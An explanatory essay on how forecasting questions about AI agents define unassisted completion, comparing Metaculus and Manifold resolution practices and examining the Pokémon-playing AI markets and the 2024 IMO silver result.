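# Defining unassisted completion in forecasting questions about AI agents

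## How forecasting questions about AI are written and settled

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding the answer. People assign probabilities to the possible answers before the outcome is known. Later, a resolver, which can be a person, panel or platform, applies the criteria and declares the result, such as YES, NO, a date or a number.

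Forecasting questions about AI often depend on the word "autonomously" or a similar term, such as "unassisted", "on its own" or "without human intervention". For example, a question might be whether an AI will win a contest, finish a video game or prove a theorem without help. But people always help to some extent. They pick the task, write the instructions, build the software around the model, decide when to stop it and check its output. Unassisted completion can therefore only mean finishing a task with no human help beyond what the question allows. If the author doesn't specify what help is allowed, the resolver has to decide after other people already have points or play money at stake.

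Two sites, Metaculus and Manifold, host many of the public questions of this kind, and they handle disagreements about wording very differently.

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly and combines them into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It scores each forecaster once a question resolves. In an example from the site, a question stays open for five days and resolves YES. A forecaster who held 80% throughout earns +70 on one of the site's scores, and another who joined on the second day at 20% gets −68. If the question had resolved NO, the same forecasts would have given the first forecaster a negative score and the second a positive one.

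Manifold is a prediction market where users trade shares in outcomes with a play currency called mana (M), which they can't convert to cash. A YES share pays M1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, so a price of M0.75 corresponds to a 75% chance. Anyone can open a market on almost anything, which is much of the site's appeal and the reason so many of its markets have loose criteria.

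### Who declares the answer

On Metaculus, volunteer moderators review and edit the questions users submit, but only administrators can resolve them. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors not to appoint themselves or other users as judge. The administrators treat resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract". They follow the text wherever a reasonable reading yields an answer, and the criteria override the background section if the two conflict. Administrators can also reverse a resolution that turns out to be mistaken.

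On Manifold, whoever created the market resolves it, using their own judgment. Moderators overturn the creator only in exceptional circumstances, which Manifold's moderator instructions define. If a creator "blatantly misresolves", meaning that everyone agrees the answer is wrong under the criteria, a moderator may correct it. If the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", the moderator may comment but has to leave the resolution alone. Almost any definition of "autonomously" will be defensible, so creators have nearly complete discretion over how to apply the word.

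Manifold lets creators trade in the markets they will judge. It lists betting YES on your own market as a normal use of the site, for people who want to commit themselves to a goal. Its *Guidance for running a market* tells creators not to exploit technicalities on their own markets. If only the creator and their friends can know the outcome, the market normally doesn't count towards the site's rankings, and an exception requires, among other things, that the creator not trade in it. Under Manifold's moderator rules, a creator who profits from an ambiguous resolution gets the benefit of the doubt and a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. Repeat offenders can have the market cancelled or corrected, and moderators report them for possible fines or bans.

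This arrangement understandably makes traders nervous. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a market in which two people, one of them the market's creator, kept placing larger and larger orders on YES, while other users began to wonder in the comments about insider trading. James Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, has defended the general setup by arguing that nobody has to take part, and that anyone who dislikes how a creator resolves a question can stop betting in that creator's markets. That's a decent argument about the long run, in which careless creators lose their audience, but it doesn't help people who already hold shares when the creator resolves the question.

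Some question creators publish house rules for their markets. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi says he will resolve a market before the outcome is known if it trades above 95% or below 5%, he agrees with the price, and too little doubt remains to keep the market interesting. He waits if a cancellation is still plausible. A trader who has read only the market's resolution criteria could miss this rule.

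### Changing the rules after people have started forecasting

A clarification is a ruling on what the criteria mean, added after trading or forecasting has begun. Both sites allow them.

Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question is open, and typically notes any change in the question's text and in the comments. Its administrators weigh fairness to people who have already forecast. They are most willing to clarify when a question has just opened, when its criteria contradict each other, or when they can add detail without substantially changing the meaning. Someone who points out an ambiguity only after the question has closed faces a higher standard of evidence. Administrators therefore have little room to clarify a vague term like "autonomously" long after a question has opened. If half the forecasters took it to permit hints and half didn't, any clarification about hints would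 change the question's meaning for at least one group.

Manifold, by contrast, expects creators to clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have made outdated. They mostly do this in the comments, in reply to a trader's question. An AI tool then turns some of these replies into dated entries in the market's description, labeled "AI summary of creator comment".

The tool misses some comments. In February 2025 a user called FranklinBaldo opened a Manifold market on this, *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update* (2025), and resolved it at 50%, meaning that by his own count half of his relevant comments had made it into the description. The market was tiny and he decided which comments were relevant, so the number means little. But it shows that the description and the comment thread can differ, and that a trader who reads only one may not know the current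 rules. In a discussion on Manifold, in a copy from March 2026, one user warned that AI-written descriptions often contradict themselves and that creators then post "corrections" that move the probability dramatically.

### Closing a question without an answer, or borrowing one

Annulment means closing a question without an answer, with forecasts unscored or stakes returned. Metaculus has used the term since April 2023 and distinguishes it from an "Ambiguous" resolution, which is also unscored. A question is Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, because reports conflict or a data source has vanished, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question isn't. A question would naturally resolve as Ambiguous if a laboratory claimed that its system did a task alone, released no records, and nobody could find out whether the claim was true. It would naturally be Annulled if everyone knew exactly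 what an engineer typed during the task, but the criteria didn't say whether typing it was allowed.

Only Manifold's moderators and staff can cancel a market by resolving it N/A. Traders then get their mana back, and anyone who sold at a profit has to return the profit. Someone who bought 100 YES shares for M30 and sold them for M60 loses the M30 gain, and their balance can go negative if they've already spent it. Under Manifold's moderator rules, if the close date has passed, the criteria are unclear and the creator can't be reached, three moderators review the case. The market resolves N/A unless all three agree on an answer.

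Manifold also lets creators resolve yes/no markets to a percentage, which Metaculus doesn't offer for yes/no questions. At 40%, each YES share pays M0.40, although Manifold recommends a full YES or NO unless there's a good justification. In an early 2025 Manifold thread, *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, users discussed paying out unclear markets at a fair estimate of the probability instead of cancelling them. The market's own price would be the obvious estimate, but traders who expected it to be used would try to move it in their favor. An estimate from a panel of moderators might be harder to manipulate.

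Under a deferral rule, a question takes its answer from another question or from a named person. Metaculus tells its moderators to avoid questions that depend on other Metaculus questions, because every term in the criteria matters and each added link makes it easier to simplify or misread them. It allows one form of deferral to people, the Resolution Council, which is an individual or group with authority over a question that the site thinks could be among its top 1% for impact. Elsewhere, question writers have let the parties to a bet decide, as with the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

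A related mistake is to make a question depend on someone using a particular word. Metaculus advises against this unless the word is a formal or well-defined term, because people under pressure choose vague or softened phrasing. Companies announcing AI results are instead under pressure to use strong words, but the advice still applies. If a question "resolves YES if the developer describes the result as autonomous", forecasters are mostly predicting the wording of a press release.

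### One event, two answers

Here is a question invented for illustration. COBOL is an old programming language that many businesses still depend on.

> Will an AI agent autonomously translate a payroll program of at least 100,000 lines from COBOL into Java before January 1, 2028? This question resolves YES if the new program passes the original program's full test suite.

Suppose a software firm spends three weeks writing instructions and building tools for its agent. The first two runs produce unusable output. In the third, the agent gets stuck on a tax routine, repeatedly breaking it and repairing it the same way. On the fourth day, an engineer types one sentence telling the agent that the old program always rounds down. The agent fixes the routine and finishes on the ninth day. The firm runs the tests, and they all pass.

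Two traders agree on every fact but disagree about what "autonomously" describes. One says YES because he takes it to describe who did the work, and the AI wrote every line of the Java. In his view, one remark about rounding doesn't make the engineer a co-author. The other says NO because she takes it to describe the run, which needed rescuing. Metaculus recommends checking questions with the clairvoyance test, which it associates with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could tell whether its criteria had come true. One of Metaculus's examples of a failure is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The payroll question fails too, because a clairvoyant could watch every keystroke of the run and still not know how to answer.

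If a question had two reasonable readings with opposite results, its creator would choose between them on Manifold, and the moderators would presumably accept either choice. On Metaculus, the conflict would be a reason to annul the question.

An ambiguous definition also distorts forecasts long before the question resolves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the task gets done with occasional hints allowed, and 10% that it gets done with none. If she thinks the resolver is equally likely to adopt either reading, her probability for YES is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, which isn't her view of the AI under either definition. If the question's creator then comments that small hints are fine, she moves to 40% even though nothing has happened in AI.

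So what should the author have pinned down? "Unassisted" covers at least six separate things.

- Preparation before the run is whatever people do to fit the system to the task before it starts: instructions, worked examples, special training, the choice of this payroll program over a nastier one. Every question has to permit some of it. But three weeks is long enough to write a guide to the program's quirks, and a good enough guide contains most of the solution.
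- Help during the run is any human hint, correction or change to the system after the attempt has begun. The remark about rounding is an easy case. Restarting a crashed agent, or giving it a new tool halfway through, is harder to classify, and the Pokémon markets ran into this kind of problem.
- The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code placed around a model (many sources call it a harness). It can do the engineer's job for her. If the firm had written code that compares the old and new programs' outputs and reports "values differ by rounding", no human would have said anything during the run, and the agent would have had much the same help.
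- The attempt budget is how many tries or submissions the system may make before one counts. A system that succeeds 20% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent tries with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the firm had kept quiet about its two failures, an outsider would have rated the agent far too highly.
- Time and cost need limits if the author cares about them. Nine days may be fine for payroll software and absurd for a timed exam. Computing bills matter too, because a large enough budget can buy extra attempts inside what looks like a single run.
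- The verifier is whoever checks that the result is correct and that the system obtained it as claimed. This is often not the resolver. The test suite takes care of correctness here, but only complete records of the run could show what the engineer typed, and the firm holds those.

Question writers can easily forget to specify who will verify that an agent worked unassisted, and a suitable verifier is hard to find. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Nobody can read nine days of an agent's logs in that time, so unless the site makes an exception for an important question, someone else has to check them: a contest jury, a journal, an auditor or, all too often, the company that ran the system. Proving that nobody helped is also much harder than proving that the tests passed. Metaculus warns that such a heavy burden of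 proof makes a question more likely to resolve NO, whatever the truth.

Ordinary words cause the same problems as "autonomously", even in questions unrelated to AI. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat item for under $100. Five years later, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the two bettors needed an arbiter.

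### How often questions fail

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch describe using AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of them by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each, and judged that 3 should be annulled. With a uniform prior, the estimated annulment rate is (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The team concludes that its machine-written questions do better than those on Metaculus, where the historical annulment rate is about 8%.

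They may, but the evidence is weak. The Metaculus figure falls within the team's own interval, and FutureSearch was evaluating its own product. The 3.9% also covers only the 1,499 questions that remained after filtering and removing duplicates from 14,073 drafts.

Annulments probably undercount flawed questions, since a resolver can settle a doubtful question as YES or NO instead. When Bosse and colleagues had outside forecasters rate 149 of the questions, the raters rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The automated resolver annulled only 5 of the full 1,499. In its first step, three copies of one AI model failed to agree on 131 questions, though some of those disagreements may come from poor searching rather than poor wording. The measured rate depends heavily on who resolves the questions and how willing they are to annul them.

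The questions in the sample mostly concerned regulation, markets, wars and court cases, where an official source usually announces what happened. None were about AI capabilities. Some forecasters suspect that AI questions do much worse, partly because question writers often leave out whether a system may search the web or take a majority vote over many runs. This is plausible, but it is an impression rather than a count.

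Forecasters disagree about how much a failure rate of about 5% matters. Some think traders can price it in. They argue that nobody knows in advance how an unclear case will be settled, so someone who holds many positions will win about as many of these rulings as they lose, and the gap between buying and selling prices will be somewhat wider.

One worry about ambiguous questions is that they discourage arbitrage, the practice of trading on price differences between markets, which helps keep prices accurate. Suppose one market has an event at 70% and another has it at 80%. A trader buys YES in the first for 0.70 and NO in the second for 0.20. She has paid 0.90 and will collect 1 whatever happens, provided that both markets resolve the same way. If the first resolves NO and the second YES, she loses the whole 0.90. If one market cancels, she gets that stake back but is left with a one-sided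 bet in the other. Even a small chance of divergent rulings can therefore wipe out the expected profit and leave the price difference uncorrected. Ambiguity also tends to be greatest for contested events, where people most need a reliable probability.

The worried view looks stronger for questions about unassisted AI. The relaxed view depends on unclear cases being independent, so that they average out across a portfolio. But many AI markets use the same undefined word, so a well-publicised result that involved one hint from an engineer can make all of them unclear in the same week.

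## The Pokémon markets and help given during a run

In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic promoted its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet by showing how far it could get in Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. The player trains creatures to fight, earns eight badges by beating gym leaders, and then has to defeat the Elite Four and a rival. Children regularly finish the game, but *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) reports that Claude took 35,000 actions to complete a small part of it. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, streamed Claude's attempts on Twitch as Claude Plays Pokémon, and people were soon betting on which model would finish first.

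No language model can play a Game Boy game without a scaffold. The model takes in text and images and produces text, so a program has to send it screenshots and convert its replies into button presses. The program also has to store notes for the model, because a full game is far too long to fit into its context. Every Pokémon question therefore permits some scaffold. People disagree about how much else the scaffold may do and whether the developer may change it once the game has started.

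### Sketchy's rules

The most carefully written of the Manifold markets was *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025), by a user called Sketchy ("LLM" stands for large language model). In a copy from November 3, 2025, the rules are roughly these:

- The model had to finish one of the main Pokémon games, with all the badges, by beating the Elite Four and the rival.
- Nobody could steer it mid-game. Small changes to the system were fine if they were general improvements, in the sense that the model could afterwards finish the whole game without further changes. Help with a specific thing it was stuck on was not fine.
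- Programs other than LLMs could give only minimal help. Sketchy thought the automatic pathfinding in Claude's scaffold was "a little bit cheating", and that something "roughly twice as bad" might start to disqualify a run.
- Nobody could train the model specifically on Pokémon or on video games in general.
- The model could have any number of attempts, although Sketchy reserved the right to reject one that involved "obscene abuse of save states", meaning saved positions that a player can reload after a mistake.
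- Knowledge files, custom instructions and unusual ways of presenting the game to the model were all allowed.

Sketchy also offered bounties for reasonable improvements to the criteria. On March 3, 2025, a clarification repeated that developers could adjust the system mid-game as long as they didn't hint at how to get past an obstacle.

These rules settle many questions that the word "autonomously" alone would leave open. Their weak point is the phrase "twice as bad", because Sketchy didn't say what to count.

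### What the scaffolds did

Claude's main rival was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming its attempts at Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, on March 28, 2025. In April, Julian Bradshaw compared Zhang's scaffold with Claude's in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025). Both scaffolds supplied screenshots with extra labels, data read directly from the game's memory, a place to save notes, and a second copy of the model that occasionally criticized how the first was playing.

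The Claude and Gemini setups differed most in navigation. Claude could pick a spot on the current screen and a program would walk the character there, but Claude had to find its own way to anything off-screen. For Gemini, a program recorded every tile it had seen and gave it a text map of the current area, including doors and where they led. The program also worked out which tiles Gemini could reach at that moment.

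For difficult routes, Gemini could call the Pathfinder, another copy of Gemini that planned a path by reasoning through a search algorithm step by step. A third copy handled the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player must push boulders onto switches to open gates. Its instructions described how to examine the gates and switches and plan a sequence of pushes.

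On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asks viewers not to treat it as a benchmark, since Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. When a Reddit user asked why Gemini had been so much more successful than Claude, Zhang answered that Gemini had a better framework.

### Why Gemini's first win didn't count

Gemini finished the game on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours. Google's report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), calls this the development run because Zhang modified the scaffold as difficulties arose. On April 14, for instance, he added the Pathfinder, which enabled Gemini to solve a maze in the Team Rocket hideout. He also added the boulder solver during this run.

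On the day Gemini won, a user posting as JulianBradshaw (presumably the same Bradshaw) told Sketchy's traders that he didn't think the run should count and gave the boulder solver as an example of the changes he had in mind. Sketchy agreed that the run was "significantly over the boundary".

This seems to be the right reading of the rules. Zhang wrote the boulder solver for one kind of puzzle, which was a serious obstacle for Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model without a dedicated solver, reached Victory Road fairly quickly and then stayed stuck in the boulder puzzles for months, according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a post that Bradshaw edited and a friend mostly wrote. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 4.6 reportedly struggled mainly from failing to see the switches, and Gemini had better vision. Zhang also says that Gemini could occasionally solve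 the puzzles without the extra copy.

### Why the rerun did

Zhang then started a new attempt on May 17 with the finished scaffold and a slightly newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. He restarted it on May 22 so that viewers could watch it alongside a new Claude model, which is why one comment calls the winning attempt "run #3". He promised on his page to leave the prompts and tools alone and not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and reset the run.

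Five of the seven clarifications in Sketchy's market are dated June 4, 2025, thirteen days into this attempt. Sketchy ruled that the rerun would count even with the boulder solver, because the criteria had never banned game-specific prompting or scaffolding, the solver had been there from the start, and an LLM was still making the decisions. Sketchy said an ordinary program that solved the puzzles "would be different", described the setup as on the edge of what was acceptable, and promised to be very skeptical of any further assistance.

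Zhang made two changes during the rerun, as JulianBradshaw reported in the thread. The first made the navigation code wait when a moving character was in Gemini's way, instead of bumping into them. The second fixed an error that made the scaffold treat certain trees as impassable whenever a particular item was in storage. Zhang considered the first a convenience that saved time and the second a bug fix. Sketchy didn't rule on either change separately, but accepted the run "with the current setup", which seems to have included both.

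That was reasonable, since neither change gave Gemini any information about how to beat the game. But the tree bug illustrates a problem that will arise more often as scaffolds do more. If a model relies on a program's list of reachable tiles, one mistake in the list can block its progress entirely, and the developer must then either intervene or let the run fail because of his own error.

After Gemini finished, JulianBradshaw confirmed that Zhang had made no further changes and passed on someone else's objection about the map. A trader called AhronMaline pointed out that Sketchy had explicitly said the run would count and that people had bet on that basis. Sketchy resolved the market YES on June 10, 2025.

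### Was the map too much help?

Sketchy's limit on "non-LLM programmatic assistance" did not apply to the boulder solver, because the solver was another copy of Gemini with different instructions. It did apply to the map, which was ordinary code.

A user called jack thought the setup exceeded the "twice as bad" threshold. Gemini's map covered the whole area and labeled the doors and gates that Claude was always misreading, whereas Claude's pathfinding covered only one screen. On Discord, a user called MrCheeze said the map was "more like 100x as much help" as Claude's tool. MrCheeze's main example was the Safari Zone, a park where the game limits the player's steps, so wandering semi-randomly never works. MrCheeze thought no model was close to crossing it unless the scaffold supplied a map of what the model had already explored.

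JulianBradshaw replied that the map only filled in as Gemini explored, so it was a kind of knowledge file, which the rules allowed. He added that Claude and o3, an OpenAI model that was attempting the game with a similar mapping tool, received the same sort of information in a less refined form. Since the market was explicitly about Anthropic's benchmark, he thought it must have been intended to permit scaffolds like these. Sketchy's own reason for resolving YES was that Gemini still made the decisions.

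The reply about exploration is a good answer to the charge that the map was a walkthrough, but a weaker one to MrCheeze's complaint that the scaffold did Gemini's remembering for it. A model that writes its own notes has to decide what to record and record it correctly, and a program that logs every tile does both for it. The list of reachable tiles isn't really a record, because the program had to calculate it. Zhang defended the map by saying that humans build mental maps as they play and that LLMs couldn't yet do so independently, which more or less concedes that the map supplied an ability the model lacked.

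Later runs weaken the claim about the Safari Zone, at least for newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 got through it in about 8,000 steps using its own notes, with no map of this kind. It remains unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have got through without one.

It's hard to say who was right about the threshold, because neither "twice" nor "100x" had a unit. Someone could have run one model with each tool and compared how many actions it needed, but Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would require at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models. Neither team had published its full scaffold, so people who traded on this clause were mostly forecasting Sketchy's impression of two programs that Sketchy couldn't inspect. The ruling was defensible, which was enough on Manifold.

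### Does it matter when the help arrives?

Sketchy's decisions depended heavily on when help was added. Sketchy disqualified one run because the boulder solver was added halfway through, but accepted the next run, which had the solver from the start.

There is a good case for requiring a fixed scaffold, even though the rule looks arbitrary. When a developer changes the system during a run, a human has noticed that the model is stuck, worked out why, and decided what to do about it, which is a large part of what the model is supposed to do. With a fixed scaffold, the model has to recover from its own mistakes. Verification is also easier, because an observer only has to check that nothing changed, without judging whether each change was a hint.

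But a developer can convert help during a run into help beforehand by restarting. The development run showed Zhang where Gemini got stuck, and he applied all of those lessons to the rerun. With unlimited attempts, he could have repeated this until the scaffold covered every obstacle in the game. Sketchy's YES is therefore good evidence that the combined system could finish Pokémon Blue with almost no intervention, but much weaker evidence that Gemini could get past an obstacle nobody had prepared it for. A question about whether a model can handle unprepared obstacles would have to use a game on which the developer had never watched the model fail, or ban game-specific scaffolding.

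### Other markets, other wordings

Two other Manifold markets drew the line in different places.

| Market creator | Human help during the run | Help built in beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchy | General improvements, but no help with a specific obstacle | LLM helpers allowed, other programs "minimal" | YES on June 10, 2025 |
| BraydonDymm | None beyond initial prompting, scaffolding and setup | Scaffolding and tools allowed, no stated limit | YES on June 12, 2025 |
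| SteveSokolowski | Prompt and settings changes, but no button presses or direct instructions | No stated limit | Still open on April 19, 2025 |

BraydonDymm's *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* (2025) survives in a copy from June 20, 2025. Its wording is strict about the run but very lenient about everything before it. Read literally, it would rule out even Zhang's repair of the tree bug. But one commenter imagined an "AI" that reads the game's random seed from memory and looks up an exact list of button presses for each of the 256 possible seeds, and that might well satisfy the text if an LLM were involved at some point.

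Nobody had to settle this for the market, because Gemini had played Blue and the question was about Red. Gemini's win in early May drew congratulations in the comments, but the market stayed open until June 12, when a commenter reported that o3 had beaten Red. Nobody in the thread asked what help o3 had received.

SteveSokolowski's market, *Before which date … will any model conquer Pokémon Red or Blue?* (2025), offered a series of dates and required one model version to play the whole game. On April 11 he clarified that a run was disqualified if a human pressed the buttons or told the model to take a specific action. He allowed changes to the prompt, such as an instruction to use eight memory files instead of four.

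Users soon found a hard case. To get an item called the Lift Key, the player has to talk to a certain member of Team Rocket twice, because of a bug that the makers fixed in a later version of the game. Zhang had told Gemini about the bug. A user called lemon10 suggested that this help might invalidate the run. SteveSokolowski called it "a really fine line", since a human who hadn't heard of the bug might never get past that point either, and asked for other opinions. He hadn't ruled by April 19, the date of the copy.

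His argument shows that the obstacle was unfair, but the clarification was about what a human had told the model, and "talk to him twice" is a specific action. Bradshaw reports a more serious intervention, in which Zhang directly instructed Gemini to stay on one floor of the hideout and solve its maze. Gemini did not comply and left the floor, but the instruction still seems to break the rule, which didn't require the model to obey. Zhang's own page

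says the Lift Key hint was the only specific one he gave, so a resolver who relied on it would have missed this instruction.

The hint could have decided several of the market's answers. If the development run counted, every date from May 8 onwards was a YES. If it didn't, the four remaining dates in May were all NO unless another model had won by then. SteveSokolowski correctly guessed that Zhang would probably run the finished system again from the start, which would delay the resolution.

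Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) instead covers a single named project, so the resolver doesn't have to compare different teams' tools. This also suits people who regard Claude's stream as the best test of progress in the models themselves. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* takes this view because similar projects give their models significantly more help.

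The forecasts were too optimistic. In early July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was July 13, and by October the estimate had moved past the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. One person who had followed the question said he was partly to blame because he had regularly given forecasters his impressions of Claude's progress.

Naming a project in a question doesn't hold the scaffold constant, either. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in on parts of the screen and for saving screenshots, and he let Claude press more buttons per step. He had also removed earlier help, including the second Claude that criticized the first. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says that nobody knows how the older models would have done with the new setup.

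### Measuring what a scaffold contributes

The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, provides better evidence about how much scaffolds matter. Its organizers, Karten and colleagues, had AI systems play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, a stretch they divided into 15 milestones. The streams pause the game while the model generates its response, but the competition kept the game running, so slow reasoning used up time.

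With no scaffold, the leading models completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered around, repeated actions that had already failed, or got stuck in dialogue loops. The organizers' scaffold added a pathfinding tool, stored knowledge, and separate helpers for planning, fighting and checking progress. With it, both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the end, but their times differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes.

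The organizers also ran models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are general programming tools. These setups could also use pathfinding, but they lost track of their progress in the game. Karten and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to long-term memory and detailed plans. This complicates Sketchy's standard, which compared scaffolds with Claude's pathfinding.

More help doesn't always improve the result. The organizers found that access to Pokémon wikis sometimes made their agent worse, because it retrieved contradictory information or applied advice meant for another version of the game. A rule that ranks scaffolds by how much they contain could therefore put them in the wrong order.

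Six of the 22 teams with valid entries completed all 15 milestones. The winners, Heatz, took 40 minutes 13 seconds. They had an LLM break the task into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks on the results. Sketchy's ban on game-specific training would have excluded this method. The fastest entry that relied on an LLM and a scaffold throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes, slightly longer than the human average of 1 hour 22 minutes.

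Another finisher, Deepest, made almost the opposite choice to Zhang's. Its agent got no map data from the game's memory and had to plan its routes from what it had seen. But it did have a guidebook, which recommended a starting creature because it would do well against the first gym leader, along with pictures of the buildings it needed to find. The team describes the agent as "fully autonomous", which is true of the run but leaves out the guidebook.

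Karten and colleagues conclude that such results measure a model and its scaffold together. The same problem affects ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which the same model can get very different scores with different scaffolds. The evidence from Karten and colleagues is limited because they were testing their own scaffold against alternatives, stopped at the first gym, and used models that are no longer the best available.

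### How far models get with simpler scaffolds

Newer models need much less help. After criticism of his elaborate setup, Zhang had Gemini finish the game with setups that gave it progressively less help. By about March 2026, Gemini had won with a scaffold comparable to Claude's, without the map, the ready-made Pathfinder and boulder solver, or the list of reachable tiles. It could still use Python programs to find routes, but it wrote them itself, so whether they count as help is debatable.

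General programming tools now get further as well. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) ran several models in one such tool, OpenCode. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all earned the first badge in Pokémon Blue, while Kimi K3 stalled early. Opus 5 was the fastest at 160,021 frames, or around 45 minutes of game time, compared with about 11 minutes for the human record. The PokéAgent Challenge used a different game, so the results aren't directly comparable, but earning a badge is a large improvement on losing track of the game.

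Anthropic made the strongest claim when it launched Claude Fable 5, saying the model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only raw screenshots. The company published no code, costs or number of attempts. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page* (2026) describes a blogger's attempt to reproduce the result with a scaffold of about 800 lines of code. Each turn, the scaffold gave the model a screenshot and its own notes, with no map or data from the game's memory. Fable 5 earned the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and the run stopped at 2,000 turns. This single attempt supports Anthropic's claim up to the first badge, but the rest of the game, including the mazes and puzzles that held up earlier models, remains unconfirmed.

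The blogger had told Fable 5 not to rely on prior knowledge of Pokémon, but its reasoning shows that it did. It correctly predicted which creature its rival was about to choose, and it wrote down a delivery errand, including the town and the person to visit, 141 turns before the game assigned it. None of the three Manifold markets had a rule against using prior knowledge. Sketchy prohibited training aimed at Pokémon, but a model that had learned the plot and locations from ordinary web pages would still qualify.

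## The 2024 Mathematical Olympiad and the limits on time and translation

The Pokémon markets had deadlines but no limit on playing time, and Gemini's first win took 813 hours. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, does limit time, giving each contestant two sessions of 4.5 hours with three problems in each. In July 2024, two AI systems from Google DeepMind earned enough points for a silver medal, but they took up to three days, and people had first rewritten the problems in a language the systems could read. Manifold users then had to decide whether the result counted.

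### What the two systems did

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. It combined a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. It trained for weeks by trying to prove or disprove millions of problems. AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry, paired a language model with a program that makes logical deductions.

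AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, so the four complete solutions earned 28 out of 42, the top of the silver range. Gold started at 29, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it.

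DeepMind had Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former IMO gold medalists, score the solutions under the contest's rules. Myers had also chaired the committee that selected the problems. The scores were therefore fairly reliable, and people argued instead about the conditions under which the systems worked. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. For the other three problems, DeepMind gives only a maximum of three days.

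Google DeepMind (2025) surpassed the 2024 result a year later with a reported gold-level score. The 2024 result is still relevant because two people running Manifold markets had to rule on it, and their reasons apply to any timed task.

### The two rulings

A user called Forrest had opened Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver on any International Math Olympiad*, which ran to the end of 2025. Its description gave no real criteria, only a link to a related market on gold. When traders asked about DeepMind's result, Forrest saw two possible objections, the manual translation and the time limit, which DeepMind had exceeded "by roughly a factor of 15". He thought the translation was acceptable but the time wasn't, so the market couldn't resolve YES yet. He added that he hadn't looked into it in depth and might change his mind.

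Forrest also said he would probably defer to Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researchers whose bet the gold market was based on, if either gave an opinion. A trader in Forrest's thread claimed that one of the people behind the bet had accepted manual translation. In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold*, a trader made the narrower claim that Christiano had said formal proofs count. Accepting an AI's answer in Lean doesn't imply accepting a person's translation of the question into Lean. Neither claim mentions time, which was Forrest's reason for withholding a YES.

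A trader who had sold M937 of YES shares complained that all this belonged in the description. Forrest thought a comment was probably good enough, but conceded that a better market creator would have given an opinion sooner. A stored copy of the page shows no final resolution, although the same trader had said that the question "resolves YES".

Floris van Doorn opened Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?* and promised not to bet on it. Each year resolves separately, with YES meaning that an AI got enough points for at least a bronze medal. Van Doorn's ruling was final, but he would defer to a neutral party if one judged the AI's performance, and would otherwise judge it himself. The AI had to be written and trained before the contest, and a human or a program like Lean had to be able to check its proof in a reasonable time.

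No official ruling was coming, so van Doorn paused trading and invited arguments from the two main holders of YES for 2024. He strongly favored NO. In his view, the spirit of the market was whether the AI had beaten all the contestants who failed to win a medal, and three days gave it an unfair advantage. He also pointed out that DeepMind's employees spoke of "silver-level performance" in their talks and didn't claim that the system would have won a medal. He resolved 2024 to NO and later resolved 2025 to YES.

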